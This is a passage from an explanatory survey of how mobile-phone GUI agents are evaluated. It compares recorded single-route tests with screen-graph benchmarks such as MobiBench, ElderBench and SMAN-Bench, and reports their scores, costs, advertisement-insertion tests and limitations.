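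Results for smaller specialised models are harder to reconcile with live performance. GUI-Owl-7B completed none of the 508 tasks in *MobiBench*, although other papers report successes on AndroidWorld. Most of its failures involved opening the app or declaring the task finished. When the developers excluded those two actions, its completion rate rose to 36.2%. They suggest that training data contains too few examples of these actions. A single systematic mismatch can reduce the whole-task score to zero, even for an agent that can complete tasks live.

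#### Cost and remaining gaps

Annotators worked through 991 pages for the AndroidWorld tasks. The developers estimate that recording every valid route separately would have required about 6,533. By comparison, AndroidWorld's own checks take 17,458 lines of code for 116 tasks. Running an agent live took about five times as long as the recorded test.

In *MobiBench*, a wrong action fails the task immediately, so the test cannot measure whether an agent recovers from mistakes. It also leaves out crashes, unexpected pop-ups and tasks that span several apps. If an update moves a button, annotators have to record the new screen and review its valid actions again.

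### Joining demonstrations into graphs

A graph of screens can record where alternative actions lead. Each node is a screen, and each link is an action that leads from one screen to another. The agent can keep its own history and follow any route through the graph that reaches the goal.

#### ElderBench

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 249 phone tasks collected from interviews with 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China. The requests are often indirect, such as a complaint that the sound is too low. Agents attempt 130 of the tasks live. They attempt the other 119, in five apps for services such as payment, shopping and travel, on recorded graphs because of privacy concerns and because the apps' content is unstable.

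To build a graph, annotators carry out each task on a physical phone in several valid ways. Software compares the text, on-screen elements and app of each recorded screen and merges screens that appear equivalent. If one person reaches a product page through search and another through a menu, both routes can lead to the same node. The agent must reach the final node and declare the task finished. A tap can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text does not have to match exactly.

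The table shows completion rates for some of the nine agents.

| Agent | 130 live tasks | 119 graph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |

UI-Venus-1.5 has the highest graph score of the nine agents but only the sixth-highest live score. The two sets contain different tasks in different apps, so this does not show that the graph test ranks agents wrongly. Zhan and colleagues also caution against treating the results as a controlled comparison. The lower graph scores may reflect harder tasks, missing routes or the inability to recover. Running both tests on the same tasks would help separate these causes, at least for apps where live attempts are safe.

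The graph takes more work to make than an ordinary recording because people must demonstrate each task several times. It also contains only the routes they took. If an agent finds another valid route, its action has no matching link. Wrong turns are missing too, so an agent cannot open the wrong page and then return.

#### SMAN-Bench

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mobile3M, the map of 49 apps that *BacktrackAgent* also used. Automated exploration of the apps on emulators produced about 3.1 million screens and 20 million actions. Because the exploration was not limited to successful demonstrations, the map can include wrong turns and ways back from them.

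The project merges two screens into one page if their available actions and their pixels are similar enough. It can also merge screens whose buttons have the same values, as when two browsers show results for the same search. AI models then write instructions that fit routes through the map, using templates with blanks for details such as a product's size or colour.

During a test, the agent's own actions determine which screen it sees next, and it succeeds if it reaches an accepted final page within the step limit. Xu and colleagues compare this with an ordinary recorded test, in which every action must match one route. The table shows the success rates of three agent designs, all using GPT-4o, on the simpler tasks.

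| Agent design | One route | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 27.5% | 30.5% |

AppAgent beats Mobile-Agent-V2 on the single route but falls behind it in the graph. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Mobile-Agent-V2 checking the result of each action, which helps only when a mistake changes what the agent sees next.

The graph score was higher in 21 of the paper's 30 comparisons on simple and complex tasks, lower in seven and the same in two. With Qwen-VL-Max, AppAgent's success rate on simple tasks fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. Graph scoring gives credit for alternative routes, but the agent is no longer corrected after each mistake.

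Xu and colleagues take the generally higher graph scores as a sign that the test better reflects what agents can do. But a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and the paper's main results don't compare graph scores with live completion rates for the same agents and tasks.

#### Adding advertisements

Recorded tests can also include disturbances that the demonstrator never saw. Xu and colleagues inserted one advertisement into each of 2,504 recordings. Qwen2-VL-7B handled only 17.4% of the advertisements correctly, but its overall step accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 43.9%. OS-Atlas-7B handled 21.7% correctly, and its step accuracy fell from 48.6% to 45.1%.

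The advertisement has little effect on step accuracy because it adds only one step to the task. On a live phone, however, an agent that cannot close an advertisement may be unable to continue. Scoring the added steps separately is therefore more informative than the average. But an inserted image cannot reproduce an advertisement that disappears while the agent is deciding, or one that opens another app.

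#### What a graph leaves out

Building a map as large as Mobile3M requires extensive automated exploration, and some parts of the benchmark also need manual work. Xu and colleagues paid annotators $0.50 per step. Their 100 tasks in apps with many advertisements average 12.7 steps each, so labelling them at that rate would cost about $640.

Even millions of recorded screens cannot cover everything a user might type. Xu and colleagues provide a fixed list of searches for each instruction and count any other search as invalid, so a sensible rewording can fail. An agent can recover from a mistake only if the exploration recorded both the wrong screen and a way back.

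Merging can introduce errors. Two shopping pages may look the same even when their carts contain different items. If the software merges them, the graph can include a route that would not work in the app. The software can also reject a valid route if it fails to merge two equivalent pages.

Like an ordinary recording, a graph can become outdated. After an app update, some links may lead to different screens or no longer exist.
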